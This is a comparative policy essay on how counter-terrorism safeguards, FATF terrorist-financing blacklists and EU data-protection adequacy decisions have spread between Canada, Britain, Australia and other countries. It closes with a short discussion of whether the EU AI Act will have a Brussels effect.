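The practice began in Canada in the 1980s, when lawyers for the Security Intelligence Review Committee, the watchdog of the country's intelligence service, cross-examined government witnesses in closed hearings on deportation cases. Britain had nothing comparable when it tried to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, on national security grounds. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that he had no effective way to challenge his detention, and cited Canada as proof that a court could test secret evidence without revealing it. In 1997 Britain set up a special commission,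 with special advocates, to hear appeals against such deportations.

Canada dropped the watchdog's role in these cases when it rewrote its immigration law, in force from 2002, leaving a judge alone to examine the secret file. In February 2007 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down this procedure in *Charkaoui*, a challenge by a Moroccan-born resident of Montreal, and cited both the old Canadian practice and the British one as fairer alternatives. It gave Parliament a year to respond. In February 2008 special advocates became law in Canada, which thus readopted a safeguard that had spread from its own earlier practice to Britain through the European Court of Human Rights.

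Australia copied Britain's control orders without its special advocates. A 2013 review for the Council of Australian Governments, where federal and state leaders met, recommended that ministers consider special advocates and set a minimum for what the person must be told. The national security monitor and a parliamentary committee pressed the same points in early 2016, when the government wanted to extend control orders to 14-year-olds. Parliament adopted both measures later that year, with a disclosure test close to the one in the British case *AF*. For the eleven years before that, Australians under control orders had less protection against secret evidence than people under British ones.

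### The reviewer's journey

Britain has had a person outside government report regularly on its terrorism laws since 1984. Australia had no such reviewer for eight years after its first major terrorism statute. A parliamentary committee recommended one in 2006, but it was the case of Mohamed Haneef, an Indian doctor in Queensland, that prompted the government to act. In July 2007 police held him for twelve days, mostly without charge, because he had left a SIM card with a second cousin who was later linked to attempted attacks in London and Glasgow. Prosecutors soon dropped the case. An inquiry led by the former judge John Clarke recommended a reviewer in 2008, and Parliament created the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor in 2010.

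The Australian office improved on its British model in one respect, by giving the monitor a power to compel witnesses that the British reviewer lacks. But the Australian post has been less secure, and in 2014 the government introduced a bill to abolish it as unnecessary regulation. The government withdrew the bill a few months later, as concern grew about Australians fighting in Syria.

Canada had no independent reviewer of its terrorism laws when Forcese (2008), in *Fixing the Deficiencies in Parliamentary Review of Anti-terrorism Law*, recommended expert review modelled on the British and Australian systems. He also praised Britain and Australia for having statutory committees of parliamentarians to review national security. Canada created a similar committee in 2017 and a watchdog for all its security agencies in 2019, but neither is an individual reviewer whose job is to report on the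 terrorism statutes.

The delay in the table runs from a safeguard's start in the first country to its start in the second.

| Safeguard | From | To | Delay | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special advocates in deportation cases | Canada, 1980s | UK, 1997 | About a decade | European Court of Human Rights ruling, 1996 |
| Special advocates in deportation cases | UK, 1997 | Canada, 2008 | 11 years | Supreme Court ruling, 2007 |
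| Special advocates for control orders | UK, 2005 | Australia, 2016 | 11 years | Intergovernmental review, monitor and parliamentary committee |
| Minimum disclosure for control orders | UK, 2009 | Australia, 2016 | 7 years | The same three reviews |
| Independent reviewer | UK, 1984 | Australia, 2010 | 26 years | Inquiry into the Haneef case, 2008 |
| Statutory committee of parliamentarians on security | UK, 1994 | Canada, 2017 | 23 years | Election promise, 2015 |

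Control orders took nine months to reach Australia, while the quickest safeguard in the table took seven years. An attack created pressure for control orders, but the safeguards had to wait for a court ruling, an inquiry's report or a party's promise. Where judges could strike down the law, as in Canada's *Charkaoui* case, Parliament acted within a year of the ruling. Recommendations took longer, and the one for special advocates in Australia took three years.

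### One device, opposite results

Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 let police briefly detain a person to prevent an attack and let judges compel witnesses to answer questions before any charge. Critics' concerns led Parliament to add a sunset clause, under which both powers would expire after about five years unless both houses voted to keep them. In February 2007 the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against keeping them, and they lapsed.

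A separate provision required Parliament to review the whole Act after three years, but Forcese found that the two committees doing so reported years late. The Commons committee had changed much of its membership between hearing most of the evidence and writing its report. Neither committee had much influence on the vote on renewing the powers, and Forcese calls the debate acrimonious and at times simplistic. The Conservatives were governing without a majority, and the Liberals, whose own government had written the powers, voted against renewal. Parliament restored both powers in 2013, with a new expiry date.

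Australia's sunset clause has never ended a power. In 2014, a year before the control order provisions were due to expire, the government asked to extend them for ten years. The parliamentary intelligence committee persuaded it to accept September 2018 instead. Later extensions moved the date to 2021, 2022, 2023 and December 2026. In his speech *Counter-Terrorism Legislation Amendment Bill 2026*, Leeser (2026) said the latest bill would extend the powers to December 2029 and that the opposition would not oppose it in the lower house. On 20 November, Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Australian Government Passes Yet Another Swag of “Fascist-Ready” Counterterrorism Laws* (2026) reported that a counter-terrorism bill had passed. It was almost certainly this one, since the powers were due to expire in less than three weeks.

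A sunset clause can force a vote with very little debate. Britain's TPIM powers expire every five years unless ministers continue them with Parliament's approval. *Sunset clauses in anti terrorism laws* (PSA Parliaments, 2016) reports that a committee of MPs spent 32 minutes on the 2016 renewal, amid confusion about how many notices were in force. The full House of Commons then approved it without debate. The current term ends on 13 December 2026.

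Williams counted 54 federal anti-terrorism statutes passed in Australia in the decade after September 2001, most of which have no expiry date. One government passed 48 of them, at a rate of one every 6.7 weeks. He concluded that laws presented as emergency measures had become permanent, and that lawmakers were copying their methods into other fields. South Australia had already passed a law in 2008 allowing control orders against motorcycle gangs, and the High Court struck down part of it two years later.

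### Did review restrain the powers or legitimise them?

Forcese expected expert review to keep extraordinary powers from becoming a routine part of the law. A published report from a respected outsider would give members of parliament a common starting point, remain available when a committee's membership changed and be hard to dismiss as partisan. Australia's experience with control orders offers some support. In 2013 the intergovernmental review recommended that only the Federal Court should issue the orders, and the monitor agreed in 2017. The government refused in 2018, the intelligence committee repeated the recommendation in 2021, and Parliament adopted it in a 2023 Act. The Act also required courts to consider the combined burden of all the conditions in an order as well as each one separately. These changes seem unlikely to have happened without reviewers who kept asking for them.

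The opposite argument is that review makes a bad power look respectable. Bret Walker, the first monitor, recommended in his 2011–12 report that Parliament repeal both control orders and preventative detention, which allows police to hold a person for up to 48 hours to prevent an attack. The 2013 review also recommended abolishing preventative detention. Parliament repealed neither power, and later reviewers recommended keeping them with changes. By 2020 federal police had never used preventative detention or the special stop-and-search powers passed with it. The intelligence committee noted that the stop-and-search powers had never been used but still called them an "important part" of the country's framework, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Consideration of the Bill*. Tasmania has likewise extended two terrorism Acts to the end of 2030, although Barnett (2025), the state's Attorney-General,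 acknowledged that it had never used either.

The government has even cited a review as its reason for extending the powers. When it prolonged them for a year in 2022, its explanatory memorandum gave no justification. Ferris reports that when a Senate committee asked for one, the Attorney-General replied that the government needed time to respond to the intelligence committee's recommendations. In March 2023 a later monitor, Grant Donaldson, recommended that Australia abolish continuing detention orders, which keep terrorist offenders in prison after their sentences end. The government did not formally respond until 12 August 2026, alongside a bill extending the scheme that contains those orders.

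Reviewers also recommend new powers. The 2023 Act replaced a closed list of conditions for control orders with an open one, so an order can cover "all aspects of a person's life". That change also came from the intelligence committee. In Britain, the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 counter terrorism and national security factsheet* attributes several of the Act's measures to the independent reviewer, including a new order for diverting young suspects from prosecution. Lord Carlile, who reviewed control orders for most of the time they were in force, repeatedly told Parliament that a small number remained necessary.

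The record partly supports both arguments. Reviewers have often changed how a power works but have seldom decided whether it exists. Britain's control orders and the two Canadian powers ended when a parliamentary majority wanted to end them, and in Canada reviewers did little to help that majority. Defenders of the Australian system could fairly answer that Australia made only two control orders in the system's first eight years, and that officials who expect a monitor to read their files may ask for fewer. Comparing countries cannot test whether review has this effect, because there is no public record of the orders that police decided not to seek.

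## Terrorist financing standards and blacklists

Officials from several countries inspect another country's laws against terrorist financing, publish ratings and name the governments that fall short. By contrast, nobody outside Australia checked whether it had copied Britain's special advocates along with its control orders.

Laws against terrorist financing have spread much further than control orders. Political scientist Julia Morse gave the figures in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center about her book on the subject. In 2001, fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism. About 20 had strong laws by 2009, more than 100 did by about 2015, and nearly every country does today.

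### Two sets of rules

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost al-Qaeda between $300,000 and $500,000. The money for the hijackers moved mainly through ordinary bank transfers, which no bank flagged as suspicious.

On 28 September the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1373* (2001) under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes the Council's decisions binding on every UN member. The resolution required states to criminalize the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets without delay. The vote was unanimous, and states had 90 days to report to a new monitoring committee, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). The resolution has no procedure for challenging a freeze, and its only reference to human rights standards concerns refugee claims.

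The second set of rules came from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries had created in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. At an emergency meeting in Washington on 29 and 30 October 2001, its members agreed on eight special recommendations about terrorist financing. These included making such financing a crime, freezing terrorists' assets, identifying the people who send wire transfers, and stopping terrorists from misusing non-profit organisations.

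FATF's recommendations are not legally binding, but members had to comply fully by June 2002 or risk "counter-measures", according to International Information Programs (2001), a US government information service. Jimmy Gurulé, a US Treasury official, thought public exposure would help, and said in remarks published by the same service that the threat of it had already pushed several countries to act on money laundering. By February 2002, members had finished the first phase of assessing themselves, according to the OECD's *FATF Acts Against Terrorist Financing, Money Laundering and Non-cooperative Jurisdictions* (2002).

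Morse says that many of the early laws had large gaps and that rapid change came only after 2010, when FATF began its current system of public lists. A binding UN resolution therefore achieved less for most of the 2000s than non-binding recommendations did once FATF named the countries that ignored them.

### From inspection to the grey list

FATF has only about 40 members, but most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow its standards. FATF inspects its members roughly once a decade, in a process called mutual evaluation, and the regional bodies do the same for theirs.

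1. FATF or the regional body assembles a team of experts, mostly officials from other member countries.
2. The team compares the country's laws with each of FATF's 40 recommendations, which have included the special ones since 2012. It rates the country on each as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant.
3. The assessors visit the country to interview officials, police and banks. Since 2013 they have also rated how well the laws work in practice.
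4. The government comments on a draft, the members debate it, and FATF publishes the final report.
5. A country with too many bad ratings becomes eligible for listing. In the round of evaluations that began in 2013, 20 failing grades out of 40 were enough. The government then normally has a year to make progress.
6. If it does not make enough, FATF puts the country under "increased monitoring", better known as the grey list. The government commits to an action plan with deadlines and stays on the list until FATF is satisfied.

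FATF cannot fine a country or block its trade. Lawfare's review of Morse's book describes how banks enforce its standards instead. National regulators require banks to examine riskier customers more closely, and a customer's country is one of the main ways banks judge risk. Regulators also point banks to FATF's list. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Treasury's financial crime office told American institutions to consider FATF's position when reviewing their policies. Payments to and from a listed country can therefore become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks stop doing business there. The country's own banks then press their government to comply.

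FATF's separate blacklist contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, but FATF asks its members to apply countermeasures only against the first two. The grey list had 22 jurisdictions after a June 2026 meeting, according to Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026). In October, FATF removed four of them, including Bulgaria and Monaco, and put Vietnam on notice over slow reforms, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's Reuters report, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

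Most listed countries are poor or middle-income. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted 87 countries that had been on the list at some point. It found only three countries from the Global North on the list at the time. In 2024 FATF changed its criteria to focus on its own members, high-income countries and countries with large financial sectors.

### Do the lists work?

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (*International Organization*, 2019), Morse argues that blacklisting countries led international banks to move money away from them, and that this pressure significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing.

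In the talk about her later book, she compared how long listed and unlisted countries took to adopt a strong law. After 60 months, almost all listed countries had one, compared with about 25 per cent of the others. Listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one. None of the countries that FATF went on to list had a strong law in 2009, while about 20 per cent of the others did. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, took longer than many countries that were listed.

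A country that FATF lists for lacking a proper law usually has to pass one to get off the list, so one would expect a high rate of adoption. The comparison is good evidence that listing gets laws passed, but much weaker evidence about why governments want so badly to get off the list.

Morse's explanation is that listing costs countries money. She modelled quarterly lending between banks in different countries from 2010 to 2015, and found that lending to a country was about 14 per cent lower when it was on the list. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do*, re-ran this model and noticed that it dropped every observation missing a value for any control variable, such as inflation or public debt. This cut the data from 3,288 observations to 656, and the number of listed countries from 47 to 10.

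Removing the controls hardly changed the estimated effect of listing in the small sample, which suggests that the controls had little influence on the result. In the full sample of 47 listed countries, the effect without controls was no longer statistically significant. The analysis found no effect on cross-border portfolio investment either. A comparison without controls can miss a real effect, but a result that depends on which 10 countries have complete data is weak support for a general rule.

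Verastegui Lira (2026) supports Morse. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, she estimates that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and that inflows recover only partly after a country leaves the list.

The financial damage from blacklisting is still in dispute, but governments and banks clearly believe in it, and that belief may be enough to prompt reform. In the Philippines, remittance companies lobbied for reform. Turkey, a FATF member, changed its law after FATF threatened to expel it. The evidence of coercion is stronger here than in most cases of diffusion, because the pressure comes from an identifiable body with published demands.

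Some countries have lost international banks for reasons that have little to do with terrorism. Caribbean countries that once had four or five now often have one, partly because of the cost of these checks, and Vanuatu and Nauru had none for a time.

### Good laws, weak enforcement

FATF's ratings are much better at measuring laws than results. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96 per cent of states comply or largely comply with FATF's recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked files showed that HSBC's Swiss bank had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and field experiments have found that banks often fail to screen customers as the law requires, with those in wealthy countries among the worst.

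These examples concern laundering and tax evasion more than terrorism, but banks use the same checks for all three. *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014), an earlier assessment for the American Bar Foundation, found that FATF had never shown that complying with its standards helped achieve its objectives. It covered evaluations from before 2013, when FATF began rating effectiveness. Morse finds that countries have fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks after adopting a comprehensive law, but she warns that this is only a correlation, since a government worried enough to pass the law is probably taking other measures against terrorism.

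### The rule that hurt charities

The special recommendation on non-profit organisations, now Recommendation 8, responded to a real problem. Al-Qaeda had raised substantial sums by infiltrating charities, mostly in the Gulf, according to *FATF's Recommendation 8*, a commentary from RUSI, the London defence think tank. The 2001 text described non-profits as "particularly vulnerable" and told countries to review whether their laws were adequate, but it did not tell them to keep any restrictions proportionate.

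This omission mattered because assessors work from the text. They could mark a government down for supervising charities too little, but had no criterion for penalizing too much supervision. Peer review spread whatever the standard contained, and nobody checked for protections it lacked.

Turkey is a well-documented example. FATF published a critical evaluation of the country in December 2019, and a year later parliament passed a law whose title referred to the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Among much else, the law allowed the interior minister to suspend association board members facing terrorism charges, and it raised fines for unauthorised online fundraising. Turkish prosecutors have brought terrorism charges against many journalists and activists, so the suspension power could reach many people. STGM, a Turkish centre that supports civil society organisations, says rules based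 on Recommendation 8 harmed such organisations in Turkey and many other countries, most of all in collecting and distributing aid.

It is hard to tell how far FATF was responsible. The Turkish government had closed more than a thousand associations after the attempted coup of 2016, without FATF's involvement, and may have used the evaluation as a pretext to go further. The Civic Advisory Hub, an African research group whose work Just Security describes, emphasises overreaction more than opportunism, calling the response of governments, banks and donors "grey list induced panic". The law was already in force when FATF put Turkey on the grey list in October 2021 and urged the government to supervise charities according to their actual risk.

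FATF has revised Recommendation 8 twice. In 2016 it removed the claim that non-profits are particularly vulnerable and told countries to match their measures to the risk. In November 2023 it acknowledged that countries had misapplied the recommendation and placed disproportionate restrictions on non-profits (FATF, 2023). The new version covers only organisations that meet FATF's definition and requires "focused, proportionate" measures, according to *Plenary approves revision of Recommendation 8 and new best practices*, from the Global NPO Coalition on FATF. According to RUSI's commentary, the accompanying guidance will probably be another cosmetic change. The revision does at least give assessors grounds to criticise governments that go too far, which they lacked in 2001. In June 2026 FATF also changed its recommendation on freezing assets to protect humanitarian aid.

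### Kadi and the Ombudsperson

The UN itself lacked another safeguard, and a court forced it to act. From 1999 a Security Council committee listed people and organisations linked to the Taliban, and later to al-Qaeda, and every state had to freeze their assets. In October 2001 the committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the EU froze his assets within days. Nobody showed him the evidence, and he could not ask the committee himself to remove him from the list.

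Kadi sued, and in 2005 a lower EU court ruled that it had almost no power to review a measure that the Security Council required. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice disagreed, holding that EU judges must check every EU law against fundamental rights, including a law that carries out a UN resolution. It found that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to defend himself, to have a court review his case and to keep his property. The court annulled the freeze but gave the EU three months to correct the procedure.

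European governments now had conflicting obligations, because the UN Charter required them to freeze the assets of people on the list and EU law forbade them to do so without a fair procedure. In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. *Kadi* was the most important source of pressure for reform, but not the only one. The Council had already agreed in June 2008 to publish short reasons for each listing, and in 2009 a Canadian judge strongly criticised the system in the case of Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian whom the listing had helped to strand in Sudan.

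A listed person can apply directly to the Ombudsperson. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, puts the allegations to the applicant, and reports on whether there is still a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. At first the committee could ignore the advice. Since June 2011 a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days, unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the matter to the full Security Council. Kadi applied, and the committee removed him in October 2012, eleven years after adding him.

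The Ombudsperson is still not a court and cannot award compensation, give the applicant the full report or compel a government to disclose intelligence. Ombudspersons work on short-term contracts, without a judge's job security. The office covers only the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list. People on other UN sanctions lists have a weaker procedure, and those on national lists depend on national law.

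### Do allies ban the same groups?

Resolution 1373 leaves each state to decide whose assets to freeze. FATF's assessors check that a country can freeze assets but do not mark it down for leaving a group off its list. Allies agree on al-Qaeda and Islamic State, whose assets the UN requires every state to freeze. They have disagreed for decades about Hamas and Hezbollah, which have both political and armed wings.

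| Government | Hamas | Hezbollah |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Whole group, 1997 | Whole group, 1997 |
| Canada | Whole group, 2002 | Whole group, 2002 |
| EU | Armed wing, 2001; whole group, 2003 | Military wing, 2013 |
| UK | Armed wing, 2001; whole group, 2021 | Part, 2001; whole group, 2019 |
| Australia | Armed wing, 2003; whole group, 2022 | Part, 2003; whole group, 2021 |
| New Zealand | Armed wing, 2010; whole group, 2024 | Military wing, 2010; whole group, 2024 |

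The table covers only two prominent groups, so it cannot show how often allies disagree, but it does show that close intelligence partners can take 27 years to reach the same decision. Britain, Australia and New Zealand all moved towards the American and Canadian position between 2019 and 2024. This might be diffusion, but they were also responding to the same events, including the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023.

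Their safeguards differ too. New Zealand's designations expire after three years unless the prime minister renews them. Australia had a similar rule until a 2023 Act removed it. British bans have no expiry date, and a banned group has to ask the Home Secretary to lift the ban before it can appeal to a special commission.

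## Data protection law and the conditions for market access

The European Commission, the EU's executive, names the countries that it finds protect personal data well enough, whereas FATF names those that fall short of its standards. Companies can send Europeans' data to an approved country as freely as from France to Spain. Fewer than twenty countries and territories have this approval, called an adequacy decision, and some changed their rules to get it.

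### How the categories spread

EU data protection law relies on four categories. *Personal data* is any information about a person who can be identified. A *controller* decides why and how to use the data, and a *processor* handles it on the controller's behalf. If a hospital pays a cloud company to store patient records, the hospital is the controller and the cloud company is the processor. Stricter rules apply to *sensitive data*, such as information on health, religion or trade union membership.

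Most of these categories are older than EU law. The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines already defined personal data and the data controller, and a 1981 Council of Europe treaty gave sensitive data extra protection. The EU combined the four categories in a 1995 directive and kept them in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. A foreign law that uses the same terms may therefore have taken them from one of the earlier texts.

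In the latest count, by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), 179 of the 240 jurisdictions examined have data protection frameworks, which cover about 80 per cent of the world's population (Simpson, *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*). *172 countries with data privacy laws* (Greenleaf, 2025) counts 172 countries by March 2025, starting with Sweden in 1973. An average of 3.3 countries were added each year over the whole period, and 5.4 a year after 2020. Totals depend heavily on what each count includes. An earlier edition of the IAPP directory, which Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey described after the second half of 2024 in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, gave a much lower figure than Greenleaf's.

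The wording of the laws varies more than these totals suggest.

| EU | Japan | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Personal information | Personal information | Personal data |
| Controller | Business operator handling personal information | Personal information controller | Data fiduciary |
| Processor | No separate category | Outsourcee | Data processor |
| Sensitive data | Special care-required personal information | Sensitive information | No such category |

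Japan and South Korea have EU adequacy decisions. India does not, although its definition of a data fiduciary, someone who "determines the purpose and means of processing", is nearly the same as the EU's definition of a controller.

### The two Brussels effects

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 and developed the idea in a 2020 book. The *de facto* effect occurs when companies follow an EU rule worldwide because following one standard is cheaper than following several. The *de jure* effect occurs when other governments pass similar laws, sometimes because companies that already comply want their local competitors to bear the same costs.

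Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates the de facto and de jure Brussels effects from a third process, the direct application of EU law abroad. The GDPR covers foreign companies that sell to people in the EU, so a Brazilian shop that follows it for customers in France is obeying EU law. The de facto effect begins when the shop treats its customers in Brazil the same way.

Bradford gives five conditions for the effect.

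1. The EU market is too large to abandon. It has about 450 million consumers.
2. The EU has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules.
3. Its rules are strict enough that a company following them will usually satisfy other governments too.
4. The rules target something that cannot easily leave. A bank can move its trading desk to Singapore, but no company can move Europe's consumers.
5. The company cannot cheaply divide its product. Otherwise, as *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* explains, it could make one line for Europe and another for everyone else.

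It is doubtful that data protection meets the fifth condition. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) reports that Meta introduced consent mechanisms, kept less data and stored European users' data locally. Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe, and in 2023 it was fined €1.2 billion for unlawful data transfers. The paper uses the case to argue that Bradford mistakes "compelled imitation" for approval of European values. The case also shows that a company can treat European data separately. In 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook (now Meta) changed its terms to move 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America out of contracts with its Irish subsidiary, which put them beyond the GDPR's reach.

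CEPA, a Washington think tank that maps GDPR-style laws, attributes their spread partly to shared concerns and partly to governments' wish to keep data flowing with Europe. Its map includes Albania, whose 2024 law explicitly aligns with the GDPR, though Albania is a candidate for EU membership and has to adopt EU law anyway. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), published by the Washington think tank ITIF, calls the process "regulatory imperialism" and argues that it raises costs for local firms in poorer countries. ITIF generally opposes strict technology regulation, but it has identified a real asymmetry, since a country that wants market access has no vote on the rules it must match.

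### An adequacy decision, step by step

Without an adequacy decision, a company that sends personal data out of the EU normally needs another legal basis, most often a standard contract in which the recipient promises to protect the data.

1. The Commission examines the country's law and practice, including the rule of law, individual rights, access to courts and the independence of the data protection regulator. It also looks at how far police and intelligence agencies can reach personal data. As Rijo (2026), in *Explaining data adequacy*, puts it, protection must be "essentially equivalent" to that in EU law, a test the European Court of Justice laid down in 2015.
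2. If there are gaps, the Commission negotiates with the government over new rules or written assurances.
3. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national regulators, gives a non-binding opinion on the draft decision. A committee of member states then votes on it and can block it.
4. The Commission adopts the decision and must review it at least every four years.
5. If protection declines, the Commission can suspend, amend or repeal the decision. It has never withdrawn one on its own initiative.
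6. Anyone whose data goes abroad can complain to a national regulator. If the complaint reaches a national court, the judges can ask the Court of Justice whether the decision is valid. Only the EU's own courts can annul it.

The Commission has strong diplomatic and commercial reasons to keep an adequacy decision in place. But a single complainant can trigger a court challenge, and courts struck down both adequacy decisions that have failed.

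### Japan and South Korea

On 23 January 2019 the EU and Japan recognised each other's data protection rules, nine days before their trade agreement took effect. To close the gaps the Commission had found, Japan's regulator issued Supplementary Rules, which bind Japanese companies but cover only data from the EU. Japan also gave written assurances about access by its police and security agencies and set up a procedure for Europeans' complaints.

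Suppose an Osaka manufacturer receives the personnel file of an employee at its factory in Lyon, and the file shows that she belongs to a trade union. Japanese law does not list union membership as sensitive, but the Supplementary Rules require the company to treat hers as sensitive. The company's staff in Osaka do not have this protection.

Another gap in Japanese law was that people had no right to see or correct data that a company planned to delete within six months. The Supplementary Rules gave Europeans that right as a condition of trade. Three years later, in April 2022, an amendment took effect that extended it to people in Japan.

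In South Korea, the obstacle to an EU adequacy decision was the weakness of the data protection regulator. The country had passed a strict data protection law in 2011, but the Personal Information Protection Commission it created was largely advisory, and a ministry and the communications regulator held most of the enforcement powers. In early 2020 the National Assembly transferred these powers to the commission and made it an independent agency. The change took effect that August, and the EU adopted the adequacy decision in December 2021.

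The Korean reform protected everyone in the country from the start, because a government can hardly make a regulator independent only for Europeans. The evidence of EU influence is good, since the regulator's lack of independence had held up the talks and the decision followed the reform. But the same package of amendments let companies use pseudonymised data (data with names and other direct identifiers replaced) for statistics and research without consent, which Korean businesses wanted. Market access probably did more to help a domestic coalition pass the reform than to force an unwilling parliament to act.

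The prospect of an EU adequacy decision has not always been enough to change a country's law. Australia's Privacy Act exempts most small businesses and many employee records. European regulators objected to both exemptions in 2001, but in 2025 Australia still had them and had no adequacy decision.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain already had the GDPR in its law when it left the EU, so its challenge was to keep those safeguards. The Commission limited its 2021 adequacy decisions on the UK to four years because it expected Britain to change the rules. This was the first time it had put a sunset clause in an adequacy decision. It then extended the decisions by six months while Parliament finished the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which loosened some rules, including those on automated decisions. In December 2025 the Commission renewed the decisions until December 2031.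 Only the Commission can extend them, so a British government cannot do so through a vote in Parliament. The renewal shows that a country can relax some of its rules and keep its adequacy status.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the EU has accepted arrangements that cover only the companies that sign up to them. The Court of Justice struck down the first, Safe Harbor, in 2015 and the second, Privacy Shield, in 2020. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), it did so both times because American surveillance practices failed to meet EU standards for privacy and redress. Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer, brought the complaints behind both rulings.

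The third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces participating companies' promises. A new Data Protection Review Court inside the Justice Department hears complaints about surveillance.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the EU-US Data Privacy Framework and lost in September 2025. His appeal is pending before the Court of Justice. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, warned that the framework remained vulnerable to shifts in Washington. Such a shift came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioner without cause in *Trump v. Slaughter*.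 The ruling matters because EU treaty law requires independent supervision of data protection, and the European Commission's decision approving the framework refers to the FTC 259 times, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* by noyb, the privacy group Max Schrems founded. noyb wants the Commission to withdraw the decision. In July, the European Data Protection Board asked for a review.

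Officials who run the framework told a privacy conference in November that little had changed. Alex Greenstein, of the US Commerce Department, said the FTC still had to enforce the law, and that a complaint reaches it only after several other remedies have failed. Louisa Klingvall, of the European Commission, said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data. These points are fair as descriptions of daily operation, but they do not address the treaty requirement. The review court's independence is also weak, because it depends on an executive order that a president can revoke.

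Latombe's case may never settle the matter, because the General Court judged the framework on the facts of 2023, when the Commission adopted it. The Court of Justice held in 2015 that it must also consider later events when a case reaches it through a national court. In August, Schrems told the IAPP that his lawyers were drafting a challenge based on *Slaughter*.

### India's version

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 has the usual data fiduciaries, processors and regulator, but Section 17 lets the central government exempt any state body it names, on grounds that include security and public order. An expert committee's 2018 draft had allowed security exemptions only under a law made by Parliament, and only where they were necessary and proportionate. The government dropped these conditions. It also appoints the members of the Data Protection Board, who serve renewable two-year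 terms and so depend on the government for reappointment.

The Act treats foreigners' data in the opposite way to Japan's Supplementary Rules. When an Indian outsourcing firm processes the data of people abroad under a contract with a foreign client, most of the Act's duties do not apply, though the firm must still keep the data secure. This suits the outsourcing industry, whose European clients already impose their own contractual terms, but it would make an adequacy finding very difficult. India issued the implementing rules in November 2025, and most duties begin in May 2027.

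One defence of India's approach is that the GDPR does not cover national security either, and EU treaties leave it to the member states. The Commission can examine American or Japanese intelligence agencies more closely than French ones. But people in France have other protections, including the European Convention on Human Rights, whose court can rule against their government.

### Can this happen again with AI?

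The EU's AI Act regulates products sold in Europe and has no counterpart to the adequacy decisions that helped spread data protection law, so a government that passes a similar AI law does not gain easier market access for its companies. This may be one reason why CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few imitators of the Act. Peru had passed similar laws, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting them.

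Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively expected a de facto effect for parts of the Act, especially where large American companies sell what the Act calls "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, disagreed in an April 2026 article summarised in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). He argues that companies rebuilt their data systems for the GDPR and then had no economic reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. With AI, he says, the expensive part is building the model, which can be the same everywhere. The risk assessments and disclosures around it change between markets, so a company can cheaply give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum.

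Facebook's change of contracts suggests that Christoph overstates how indivisible data protection was. This makes the contrast between data protection and AI smaller, but it does not support the prediction for AI.

He makes an exception for the most advanced general-purpose models. Rules to reduce their risks might eventually require changes to the model itself, and the EU could then influence practice worldwide if it specified those rules early enough. M. V. Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in October 2025, thinks the EU has already reached this point. Drawing on Schwab and colleagues, she argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for these models all apply to the model rather than to the product built around it. Since customising a model for each market is costly, the code becomes the global baseline for companies that sign it.

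The disagreement is therefore about where developers put the safeguards. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons changes the model in every country. But developers also use separate filters on inputs and outputs, which they can switch on or off by country. Testing before release falls between the two, because a company needs to do it only once, but it changes nothing outside Europe unless a bad result delays or alters the release there too.

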